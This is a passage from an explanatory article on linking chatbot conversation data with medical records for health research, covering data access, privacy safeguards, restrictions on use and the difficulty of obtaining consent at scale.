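Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent researchers need both money and access. A company that provides both can favour harmless questions or withhold the most revealing data. Secrecy can cause problems even when a government is in charge. They note that in other industries, promises of full confidentiality have led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

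### Safeguards and their costs

Several of these objections concern how researchers link the data and who controls it. Stein and colleagues suggest getting access to usage data by asking users to donate it or by analysing it with techniques that protect privacy. They also want governments to fund outside research and support access to data that companies do not publish. A public body could plausibly act as the intermediary, since the UK's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can require data from businesses under a 2017 law.

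A linkage project could add rules of its own. Researchers could publish their analysis plan before they see any data and keep the right to publish results that the company dislikes. A contract or law could forbid using the linked file for insurance, advertising, policing or decisions about a patient's care. The ban on use in care decisions would prevent a wrong match from affecting someone's treatment, but it would also stop researchers from warning anyone about a person in danger unless the rules made an exception.

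Consent is the hardest safeguard to combine with a large study. Finding the difference between 40 and 60 strokes took 20,000 linked patients, so researchers would have to ask 200,000 people if one in ten agreed. Those who agreed might be healthier or more trusting than the rest. A waiver of consent, like those for the Danish and Vanderbilt searches of medical notes, would be harder to justify for chats. Those patients had been talking to hospital staff, but chatbot users may have chosen a machine because no doctor would read what they typed.
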